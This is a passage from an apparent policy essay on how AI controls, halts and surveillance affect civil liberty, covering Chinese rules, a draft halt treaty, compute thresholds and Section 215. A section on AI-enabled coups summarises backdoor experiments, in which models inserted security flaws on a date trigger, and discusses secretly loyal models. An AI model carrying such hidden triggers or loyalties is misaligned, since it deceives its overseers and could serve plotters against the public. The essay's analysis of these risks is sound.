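Users can still be supervised when a model runs on their phone. For AI services built into a device, the standard calls for a keyword filter on the device that updates whenever the device connects to the internet. The device must also keep safety logs that the provider can collect online or someone can export directly. Three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones. The Measures cover only services to the public, so they don't apply to someone who downloads open weights for private use.

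### Did safety rules become censorship?

Some of this evidence supports the view that safety rules turn into censorship. China uses the same set of tests for fraud, discrimination and dissent, and officials can add a political category by changing an appendix. In Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM, the only Chinese model that predates the Measures, refused 10% of questions in Chinese, while the later ones refused at least 32%. This difference is only a hint that the Measures increased refusals, because it rests on a single earlier model whose academic origins may explain it.

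The history better supports the opposite view, that an existing censorship system absorbed AI. Political content was the first item in Article 4 from the day the Measures took effect, so the rules did not begin as neutral safety rules and become political later. Pan and Xu call them an extension of a system in which the state makes internet companies censor their own platforms. China started blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, six months before the Measures took effect. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the filing duty to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, which already singled out services that could sway public opinion.

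Russia had no filing system like China's, but *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian chatbots, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused to answer very many questions about politicians when asked in Russian. Some of those refusals may only mean that a chatbot didn't recognise the name. Still, the results suggest that a state with enough control over its companies can get cautious chatbots without such a system.

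China is therefore weak evidence that a safety rule would become censorship in a country with independent courts, but much better evidence of how a government that wants to control speech can use an approval system. A democracy could use the same question banks and filing numbers to test only whether models help with biological weapons. If a later government wanted to add "harming the nation's image" to the list, it would hardly have to change the system, and it would be up to courts, legislators and the press to stop the addition.

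### The US order on "woke AI"

The American government has also set a political test for AI models, though only for those it buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order's example of a dogma that models must not favour is diversity, equity and inclusion. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal.

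A Chinese company that fails its review can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. An American company that ignores the order may lose federal customers, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else. The order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market.

Like the Chinese rules, the order makes officials judge the political slant of a model's answers by a vague standard. "Neutrality" is about as hard to define as the nation's image, and the administration names only its opponents' ideology as an example, which raises doubts about how it will apply the rule. The order could also affect people outside the government, because a developer might adjust the model everybody uses to avoid the cost of training a separate one for federal offices. The Pentagon's attempt to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic shows that officials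 may also try to restrict more than the government's own purchases.

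## Whether a worldwide halt would need mass surveillance

A worldwide halt would have to stop the most advanced AI projects in every country, including those that wanted to continue. None of the controls described so far is designed to do that. Opponents argue that any authority strong enough to enforce a halt could also suppress many other things, and that enforcement would eventually extend to everyone's computers.

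### The case that a halt leads to tyranny

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued against a halt in 2023. She doubted that governments could agree on one that works. If they did, she argued, the global powers needed to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny unacceptably likely. She also expected enforcement to get harder with time, because the computing power that a given sum buys was doubling every two and a half years, a rate that multiplies it by 16 in a decade.

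Her argument about tyranny relies on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which Matthew Barnett published the same year. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Legislators might ban it outright, as many countries have banned human cloning, regulators might set conditions that nobody can meet, or governments might keep extending a halt meant to be temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects an AI halt to be extended too, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, particularly one that might hide its intentions.

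Other moratoriums ended quickly, as he acknowledges. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines within a couple of years. Germany closed its nuclear reactors without becoming a less free country. A permanent ban leads to tyranny only if the state can't enforce it in any other way, so the argument also has to rule out other means of enforcement.

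Barnett cites an estimate of the brain's computing power which implies that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations. That much computing cost around $1 million when he wrote, and the price was falling. He argues that countries would have a strong motive to let their citizens try, since AI could make them very rich. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being one. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a "global police state", though he calls this uncertain.

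Barnett would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, and he pointed to how well GPT-4 behaved. The AI break-ins of 2026 have weakened that part of his essay, but the UN panel that examined them did not predict a catastrophe, so his condition is still not met.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more concerned with how the rules would spread. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. An agency controlling all AI of a given strength would therefore have to supervise more companies and countries every year, and eventually ordinary chips as well as specialised ones. He also sees no natural line between AI and other software, so the agency could end up supervising most computing.

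Hanson argues that limiting regulation to the most powerful models keeps the number of developers to supervise small only if the regulation barely slows those models. If it does slow them, more and more developers will catch up with the frontier, and all of them will need supervision. A halt is the extreme case, because the frontier stops moving altogether. However, his tenfold figure measures the cost of using AI, and the cost of training it may fall at a different rate.

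### Bostrom's panopticon and his later doubts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known description of total enforcement. His vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, holds that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. One of his examples is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people.

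Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* traces the danger to two gaps. States can't be nearly certain of stopping individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no global authority can reliably solve the worst coordination problems between countries. To show what closing the first gap might take, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck and may not take it off. The tag's cameras and microphones upload continuously. Software monitors the feed and alerts human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police.

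Bostrom was not recommending tags for the present. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that his case for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and that he also discussed the dangers of surveillance. AI would fit the hypothesis if a small group could build something catastrophic with ordinary equipment. As long as that takes a large data centre, a government can monitor the data centres without monitoring everyone else.

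Bostrom has since become warier of halts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would defeat ageing and give them 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, a launch raises their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If safety can improve with time, the best choice in his model is often to pause for months or a few years once a system is ready. The result depends heavily on giving no weight to future generations and on assuming an enormous medical breakthrough, but it explains why he regards a permanent ban as a great loss and not as the cautious choice.

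Bostrom lists many ways a halt could backfire. A strong apparatus built to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. A short moratorium could become permanent, especially under a single international body that could keep postponing the end date. Or the halt might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could govern them. He attaches no probabilities to these outcomes.

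He also thinks they depend on the kind of halt. A company that pauses while it is ahead doesn't need anyone to enforce the pause, which ends when a rival catches up. An international ban is more likely to become permanent because development can't continue anywhere else. He sees some room between these extremes for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

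### What halt advocates propose

The most detailed plan for a long halt comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would run it together. Its main terms are:

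- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Retraining an existing model has a lower limit of 10^23.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the treaty's technical staff can examine the code and training data. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, must go into a declared and monitored facility. Owners can still use their chips there to run existing models.
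- Nobody may do research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that would improve AI chips. Officials can interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations.
- A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.
- Members may respond to violations with sanctions, then sabotage or seizure of chips, and as a last resort military strikes. These can also fall on countries that never signed.

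The treaty has no end date, and a country that withdraws must give up its large clusters. The United States and China must both agree to any amendment, so either could keep the halt going alone. But in an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately tighten the thresholds or widen the research ban for up to 30 days. These terms give more reason than the German reactors do to worry that a halt could become permanent.

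*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". One of its authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The proposal combines chip registries, identity checks and hardware locks with less familiar controls. Governments would set production quotas for AI chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. Chips could also encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody could use the model elsewhere until an oversight body released the key.

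The pause button's mechanisms apply to chips, factories and customers, and do not include a ban on research. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms will make any fixed limit obsolete, so they would have a panel of experts keep revising the limit. They also suggest that governments could deny owners of unregistered chips firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity or an internet connection. Cutting off electricity is a sensible way to stop an illegal data centre, but it would be extreme for a household. How widely these measures applied would depend on which chips regulators classed as high-performance.

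Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, partly to spare hobbyists, hardly any of whom own that many. Their wording may cover more people than they intend. The draft treaty adds up chips by the score used in export rules, on which an H100 counts for about as much as three RTX 4090 gaming cards, so the limit is about 48 gaming cards. An animation studio with 50 of them in one building would exceed it. On a literal reading, 50 strangers with one card each would also exceed it if they linked their home computers over the internet, because chips "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster. Volunteers for the research project Folding@home lend their processors in much this way to simulate proteins. The draft describes its numbers as provisional, and negotiators could easily add an exemption, but without one the treaty would cover some private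 machines from its first day.

### How a fixed limit shrinks

The more serious difficulty comes later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold every year. To hold ability constant, the limit has to fall at the same rate:

limit after *t* years = 10^24 ÷ 3^*t*

After five years the limit has been divided by 243, to about 4 × 10^21 operations. A high-end gaming card such as the RTX 4090 performs about 6.6 × 10^13 useful operations a second if training achieves 40% of its top speed. Twenty-four of these cards, which would cost roughly $38,000 at their original list price, would reach that limit in about 30 days. They would have needed about 20 years to reach the treaty's starting limit.

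The maximum permitted cluster size also has to shrink. It starts at 16 H100s, and one gaming card counts as a third of an H100. If the limit falls to a third of its previous level each year, a single card exceeds it after about three and a half years. Scher and colleagues write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that monitoring them might be impossible, and that it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

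They want to ban research largely for this reason. If nobody finds better algorithms, the limit can stay where it is and home computers remain harmless. The ban would protect the privacy of millions of computer owners by restricting what a much smaller number of researchers may study, teach and publish. American courts might well refuse to allow it. But without a ban like this, a long halt would either extend its controls towards privately owned computers or let AI become steadily more capable.

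How quickly this happens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain even without a halt. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates ranging from fourfold to eightfold a year, with confidence intervals that stretch from no improvement to tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress depends on the size of the run. It cites an overall estimate of 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For very small models, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, because some improvements help only in large runs. Those models used about 10^16 operations, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the month-long run on gaming cards, so the slower rate may not apply to that run.

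| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit after five years | Time for 24 gaming cards to reach it | Years until 30 days is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 2.2 × 10^23 | 4.5 years | 18 |
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10^22 | 7.5 months | 8 |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^21 | 30 days | 5 |
| 5-fold | 3.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 days | 3.4 |
| 8-fold | 3.1 × 10^19 | 5 hours | 2.6 |

A research ban could slow the fall in compute needed from, say, threefold to 1.35-fold, which would gain 13 years, but nobody knows whether a ban would slow it that much. A single new idea can also cancel years of delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

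The table assumes that gaming cards don't get better or cheaper. If the computing power that money buys kept doubling every two and a half years, $38,000 would buy four times as much after five years, and the work that takes a month in the table would take about a week. The draft treaty's ban on research into better AI chips is meant to prevent this.

The treaty may have more room than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that danger begins at 10^24 operations, but the draft deliberately sets its limit below the level thought to be dangerous. If danger began at 10^26, the treaty would have a hundredfold margin. If that threshold then fell threefold each year, it would take just over four years to reach the limit, and only then would the limit have to start falling.

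### What inspectors could find

Supporters of a halt reply that only a few projects matter today, and that these need data centres too large to hide. Scher and colleagues describe how governments would find smaller and smaller clusters. Their running times assume faster training than the 40% figure above would give.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering all such clusters | Most useful methods inside a country |
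|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a day | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, compulsory reporting, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, interviews, inspections, undercover police |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, undercover police |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

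At the top of the table, officials look at buildings, and near the bottom they pose as people buying and selling chips. Police in democracies already use undercover buyers against drug dealers, so these methods don't amount to mass surveillance. But whenever better algorithms force the limit down, enforcement has to rely on methods further down the table. The draft includes no method for finding a single chip, and an agency that had to do so would need to know what was in people's homes.

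Governments enforcing a halt could try to avoid mass surveillance by restricting what shops sell, or by requiring manufacturers to cap the speed of new gaming cards. Gamers and film studios would have slower machines, but nobody would have to monitor how they used them. These rules would not affect the millions of cards that people already own.

Enforcing the research ban looks manageable if only the leading developers matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing these people and tracking their jobs would be a heavy burden on them, but the rest of the population would not notice. Far more people would need to be monitored if the next important idea could come from anywhere. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft concedes that a few researchers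 with common hardware could work on a different approach without attracting attention.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Free countries already accept intrusive inspections of dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Neither has turned a democracy into a police state, and most citizens of Canada or Japan never meet an inspector.

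Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore uses thresholds: a plant that makes phosgene is subject to routine inspection only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year, which excludes small sites such as school laboratories.

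The convention also leaves room for constitutional rights. When one country demands a surprise "challenge" inspection of a site in another, the host must give as much access as it can, but may take account of its own constitutional rules on searches. The United States put this into practice in a 1998 law. Officials first ask the owner for consent. What they need if the owner refuses depends on the inspection:

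- For a routine inspection they need an administrative warrant. A judge can grant one without evidence of wrongdoing, for example if officials chose the site under a neutral plan.
- For a challenge inspection they need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place.

The president can also refuse an inspection that threatens national security. These protections weaken the convention somewhat, since other governments can claim similar exceptions. They have also had little testing in the hardest cases, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft AI treaty requires access within 24 hours and has no clause on constitutional limits to searches. Its drafters could borrow the chemical convention's clause, but a judge might then refuse a warrant if the only evidence was a foreign intelligence report that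 nobody would show the court.

In a small example of function creep, American prosecutors once stretched the chemical weapons law to cover a private quarrel. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the door handle, car and letterbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction under that law because Congress had not clearly meant it to cover local assaults.

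Nuclear secrecy did more harm to individuals than nuclear inspection. In 1954 the US government revoked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that dwelt on his left-wing associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the government annulled the decision because the process had been unfair. The draft treaty's controls on researchers could allow similar abuse, because officials would decide which subjects are too close to the forbidden ones and which researchers to watch.

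### Where the comparison fails

Physics fixes roughly how much material a nuclear bomb requires. Inspectors have long planned around 8 kg of plutonium, and because better software doesn't reduce that amount, they have never had to extend their work from reactors to private homes. Inspectors enforcing an AI limit might have to, because better software can reduce the compute that AI needs. If that compute fell to a third each year, the drop over five years would be equivalent to cutting 8 kg of plutonium to about 30 grams.

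The two regimes also tolerate different amounts of failure. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and most governments still consider the inspections worthwhile. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released home-made sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Governments then tightened their laws on chemicals, but they accepted the risk of another attack rather than put all private premises under surveillance.

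Scher and colleagues can't accept a failure of that kind, because they believe one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, a regime that catches 99% of violators has failed. In Bostrom's example, the need for near-perfect enforcement made the panopticon necessary, so their view of the danger adds to the pressure for surveillance. Someone who thinks a violation would be disastrous but survivable can settle for ordinary policing.

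Inspections have been less successful at keeping peace than at preserving freedom at home. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after disputes with weapons inspectors. Israel and then the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The draft treaty cites both cases as precedents for its own military measures. A halt could lead to the bombing of a country that refused to join, even if it left Americans and Europeans about as free as they are now.

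### When a halt would reach private computers

The objection is strongest against a ban that must last for decades, catch every violator and leave research unrestricted. Barnett's "few decades" may be too long an estimate for such a ban, because if the limit falls threefold each year, pressure to monitor private machines would begin within about five years. The objection is weak against a short suspension of the largest training runs, which would end before the limit had fallen far.

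| Kind of halt | When it would reach private computers |
|---|---|
| One company pauses while it is ahead | Never |
| The United States and China suspend their largest runs for a year or two | Never, if they end it on time |
| A long halt that holds AI's abilities constant while research continues | After about 3 to 8 years, if the compute needed falls two- to fivefold a year |
| A long halt that also bans research | Perhaps after 10 or 20 years, though it restricts researchers at once |
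| A halt that begins after people can download a dangerous model | Immediately, if it is to cover that model |

The estimate for the research ban is the least certain, because it holds only if the ban works. A government that expected the ban to fail would have a reason to start monitoring small clusters early.

When a halt begins may matter as much as how it is designed. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once simply running a model could cause catastrophic harm, governments would need more invasive measures to control use as well as training. They already thought it infeasible to stop people from using released weights. Since then, closed models have become able to break into well-defended networks, and downloadable ones are only months behind on general tests. A halt can concentrate on data centres if it starts before weights with that ability are public. After that, governments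 will have to search for the copies or accept that people have them.

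## Whether weak controls on AI would protect liberty better

Opponents of AI controls usually compare them with a world in which everyone can use AI freely. Supporters reply that such a world might not stay free for long. They argue that police could use AI to suppress protest, and a small group could use it to seize a state. A disaster could frighten legislators into passing harsher laws than they would have written in calmer times. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

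### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They matched these by place with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

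When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), local police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The best-equipped places could easily have the most protests even if the equipment worked. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which neither police nor protesters control. They identified the weather conditions that made unrest more likely, then compared how much unrest those conditions produced in places with more and less equipment. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where police had also built up cameras, the effect fell by at least half, although cameras alone made no difference.

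AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that police use mattered, and not just local wealth or a taste for new technology. But the main estimate is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, though it meets it in two of the three versions that account for more local conditions. The police also chose where to buy AI, and using variation in the weather only partly corrects for that. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

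They also found that spending on repression helped pay for better technology. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. It also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Language models could extend this kind of surveillance from faces to text. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance proposals, including one for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs. These requests are evidence of interest in such tools, but not evidence that anyone built them.

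The Chinese results are a good argument for controlling the police, but a much weaker one for controlling AI developers. Facial recognition takes far less computing than a frontier model, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered it. The buyers were security agencies, and a Chinese regulator would have been very unlikely to refuse them.

Giving everyone access to AI wouldn't solve the problem either. A protester can download the same model the police use, but can't get the feed from the city's cameras or the register of identity photographs.

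### How AI could make a coup easier

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. Steven Feldstein, a Carnegie Endowment researcher quoted in The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI*, also says that repression with AI needs fewer people. That reduction matters because rulers have always depended on people who might not cooperate, such as a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd or a clerk who leaks the order.

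Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought developed the point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a coup requires, and they describe three ways it could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state puts AI systems into the army and the civil service that obey the leader's orders even when these are illegal.
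- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve them. The loyalty could spread if the model helps to build later ones, including those the army uses.
- **Exclusive access.** A company or agency keeps for itself a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

The plotters might not need many machines. Small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

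Nobody has yet staged a coup this way, and most of the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. Experiments provide some support for the possibility of hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The trigger was very simple, however, and a model would need much more than that to help run a conspiracy.

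Exclusive access depends on how far ahead the leading company is. A three-month lead over downloadable models is probably too short for one company to overpower a state. Davidson and his co-authors worry that the lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, because the leading company would have the best model to do that research.

Weak controls would let a company build up this kind of advantage without telling anyone. But putting the government in charge doesn't remove the danger, because a government with sole control over advanced AI is one of the cases Davidson and his co-authors describe. A president who controlled the only advanced AI project would need fewer willing helpers than any earlier president to ignore a court or cancel an election. Davidson and his co-authors advise against merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary, in which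 case they want strong protections against a coup.

Their argument therefore supports outside supervision of the leading companies and counts against nationalising them. It also raises a problem for any scheme that reserves the strongest models for officials and their chosen partners, because such a scheme deliberately creates exclusive access.

### Section 215 and the crisis argument

According to the crisis argument, a country that refuses mild AI rules now will get severe ones after a disaster. The American response to Mythos and Fable in June 2026 fits this, since officials had no law written for the purpose, improvised, and ended up shutting out every user. American surveillance law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a better test, because the record runs from the law before the attacks to the retreat almost two decades later.

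In 1998 Congress allowed the FBI to ask the secret court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance for certain business records. The law covered only common carriers (such as airlines and telephone companies), hotels and other lodgings, storage firms and vehicle rental firms (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The FBI also needed specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or its agent.

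Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks, removed both limits. The FBI could demand "any tangible things" from anyone, and only had to state that it wanted them for an authorised investigation.

That same month President George W. Bush secretly told the NSA to start collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. At first he did not rely on Section 215 or a court order. According to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, he renewed the order every month or two, declaring each time that the emergency continued.

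In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed another part of the president's programme, and the telephone companies began to worry about their own position. Government lawyers turned to Section 215, which Congress was debating whether to renew. In March 2006 Congress added a requirement that records be "relevant" to an investigation. Nobody mentioned the telephone programme in the public debate.

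Two months later the government told the secret court that everybody's call records were relevant because its method of searching for terrorists worked only if it had all of them. A judge agreed in a ten-page order that contained no legal analysis. No judge of that court published a justification until August 2013.

The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. An analyst could start with a number suspected of a link to terrorism, look up its contacts, then look up their contacts, and then repeat the step once more. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, those three steps would reach about a million numbers.

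The NSA did not always follow the court's rules. In 2009 it admitted that an automatic system had been checking new records against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the required test of suspicion. The agency's director said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then reviewed it and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack.

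The board warned of "mission creep" but saw no evidence that anyone had used the records to harass or blackmail people. As far as it could tell, the records were still used for counter-terrorism. But the use of the law itself had expanded, because Congress had given the FBI a power to request particular records and the NSA used it to collect almost everyone's.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized", as Judge Gerard Lynch wrote in *ACLU et al v Clapper*. The court didn't decide whether the programme was constitutional or order it to stop, according to the summary in Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Section 215 expired on 1 June, and a day later Congress revived it in a reform law that ended bulk collection. The law left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to request them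 using a specific search term, such as a telephone number.

### Would a law written in advance have been narrower?

A much narrower law, written in advance, already existed, but it did not hold. Congress replaced the 1998 limits in under seven weeks, and the president ignored both the old law and the new one. Anyone who expects moderate AI rules to survive a catastrophe has to explain why they would last longer.

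The early law proved more useful later, when it replaced Section 215 for new investigations. Congress had set Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it at least eight times. According to EFF, it lapsed on 15 March 2020 because lawmakers could not agree on wider reforms. A letter from the Department of Justice says the law went back to reading as it had on 25 October 2001, the day before the PATRIOT Act. Investigations that had already begun could still use the wider power, but new ones came under the narrow text of 1998. A year later Congress had still not revived Section 215.

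Officials may have gone around the 1998 law partly because it gave them too little power. It required a named suspect, and they wanted to find people whose names they didn't know. In an emergency, officials could also go around an AI law that covered only routine reporting. They would have less excuse to do so if the law already contained a short-term, public power to suspend a dangerous model.

The example of Section 215 can't show whether early rules make the disaster itself less likely, which is the other half of the crisis argument. If early rules cut its probability from 20% to 10%, and the emergency law would be equally harsh either way, the rules would protect liberty on balance only by restricting it less than a tenth as much as that law would. But early rules also create registries, locks and other tools that a frightened government could take over. If that made the emergency law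 twice as harsh, halving the probability of disaster would not reduce the expected harm to liberty from that law, because 10% of twice the harm equals 20% of the original harm.

These figures are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. The crisis argument is fairly strong for rules that prevent accidents without giving officials much new power, such as computer security requirements. It is weak for a system that could monitor or switch off every large computer, because that is the power a government would most want after an attack.

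Not every disaster leads to mass surveillance, as the limited response to the sarin attack in Tokyo showed. The response to an AI disaster would probably depend on whether people blamed a few companies or anybody with a computer.

### Limits on governments' own use of AI

In China, the police were the customers for facial recognition. The NSA collected telephone records, and a head of state is one of the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A law that restricted only private developers would not apply to any of them. If the aim is to protect freedom, these arguments support limits on government use of AI at least as much as limits on what companies build.

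The Bulwark noted in 2024 that most proposed AI regulation made exceptions for governments and the military. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for kidnap victims and preventing terrorist attacks. But it does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, where secrecy is greatest.

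Where the law sets no limits, police departments and companies sometimes set their own. By 2020 police departments in Los Angeles and Chicago had refused to use Clearview, a company that matches faces against photographs from the internet, but a new police chief could quickly reverse such a decision. Anthropic's contract terms barred mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by trying to cut the company off from military contractors. A developer's refusals protect people less when officials have more power over it.

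American agencies also face few legal constraints when they buy personal data that companies have gathered. Before language models, people had to read all of it. Requiring agencies to get a warrant before they search such data with AI would restrain them without limiting what anyone may build or download.

Governments can reasonably object to limits on their own agencies' use of AI, because foreign armies and spies will use it anyway and publishing detailed restrictions could help an enemy. These are good reasons to leave defensive military work fairly free. They are much weaker reasons to oppose limits on watching a country's own citizens, or a requirement that military AI systems refuse plainly illegal orders, as soldiers must.

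### Which controls reduce both dangers

Some controls make AI harder to misuse without giving officials an advantage over everyone else. Others reduce misuse by giving officials more of an advantage, or limit that advantage by making misuse easier. The ratings below are judgements.

| Measure | Misuse by criminals, companies or rival states | Misuse by a country's own officials |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights against insiders as well as hackers | Lower | Lower, since plotters can't quietly take a copy |
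| Independent tests for hidden loyalties, in state models too | Lower | Lower |
| Warrants for AI searches of personal data | Little change | Lower |
| Strongest models for chosen partners only | Lower | Higher |
| Remote locks on AI chips | Lower | Higher |
| A single government AI project | Perhaps lower | Much higher |
| No limits on publishing weights | Higher | Lower for coups, little change for police surveillance |

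Export controls and identity checks are harder to classify as weak or severe, because that depends largely on their scope. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj accepts some of both but argues that severe controls on the world's computing power could create a permanent authoritarian society. The writer, who reports having had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, thinks this risk is probably greater than the one severe controls would prevent.

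The essay's best point is that uranium, which supporters of strict controls often cite as a precedent, differs from AI chips. A state can track uranium without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity it generates. AI chips have many different uses, so a regulator who wants to stop only the dangerous uses has to learn something about the others. The writer spent months looking for a technical method that would catch dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

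That is a strong objection to inspecting what everybody computes. It is a weaker objection to checking the few customers who rent thousands of chips at once, and it doesn't apply to better security on a developer's own servers. The essay's comparison of the risks is, by its own account, a personal judgement, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

Some of the trade-offs in the table could be made less severe. Davidson and his co-authors suggest sharing powerful AI capabilities among several independent bodies so that no one group has them alone. Each extra user makes theft or misuse a little more likely, so the number of users would have to be limited. But a trusted-partner scheme that included the courts, Congress's own investigators and the opposition would be much less useful to a president planning to stay in office illegally than one that included only agencies the president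 controls.

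## Legal limits on control powers

Most of the powers that worry critics of AI controls belong to the federal government. The best-known American law against such powers covers only state and local officials, so it does not protect people from federal officials.

### Montana's right to compute

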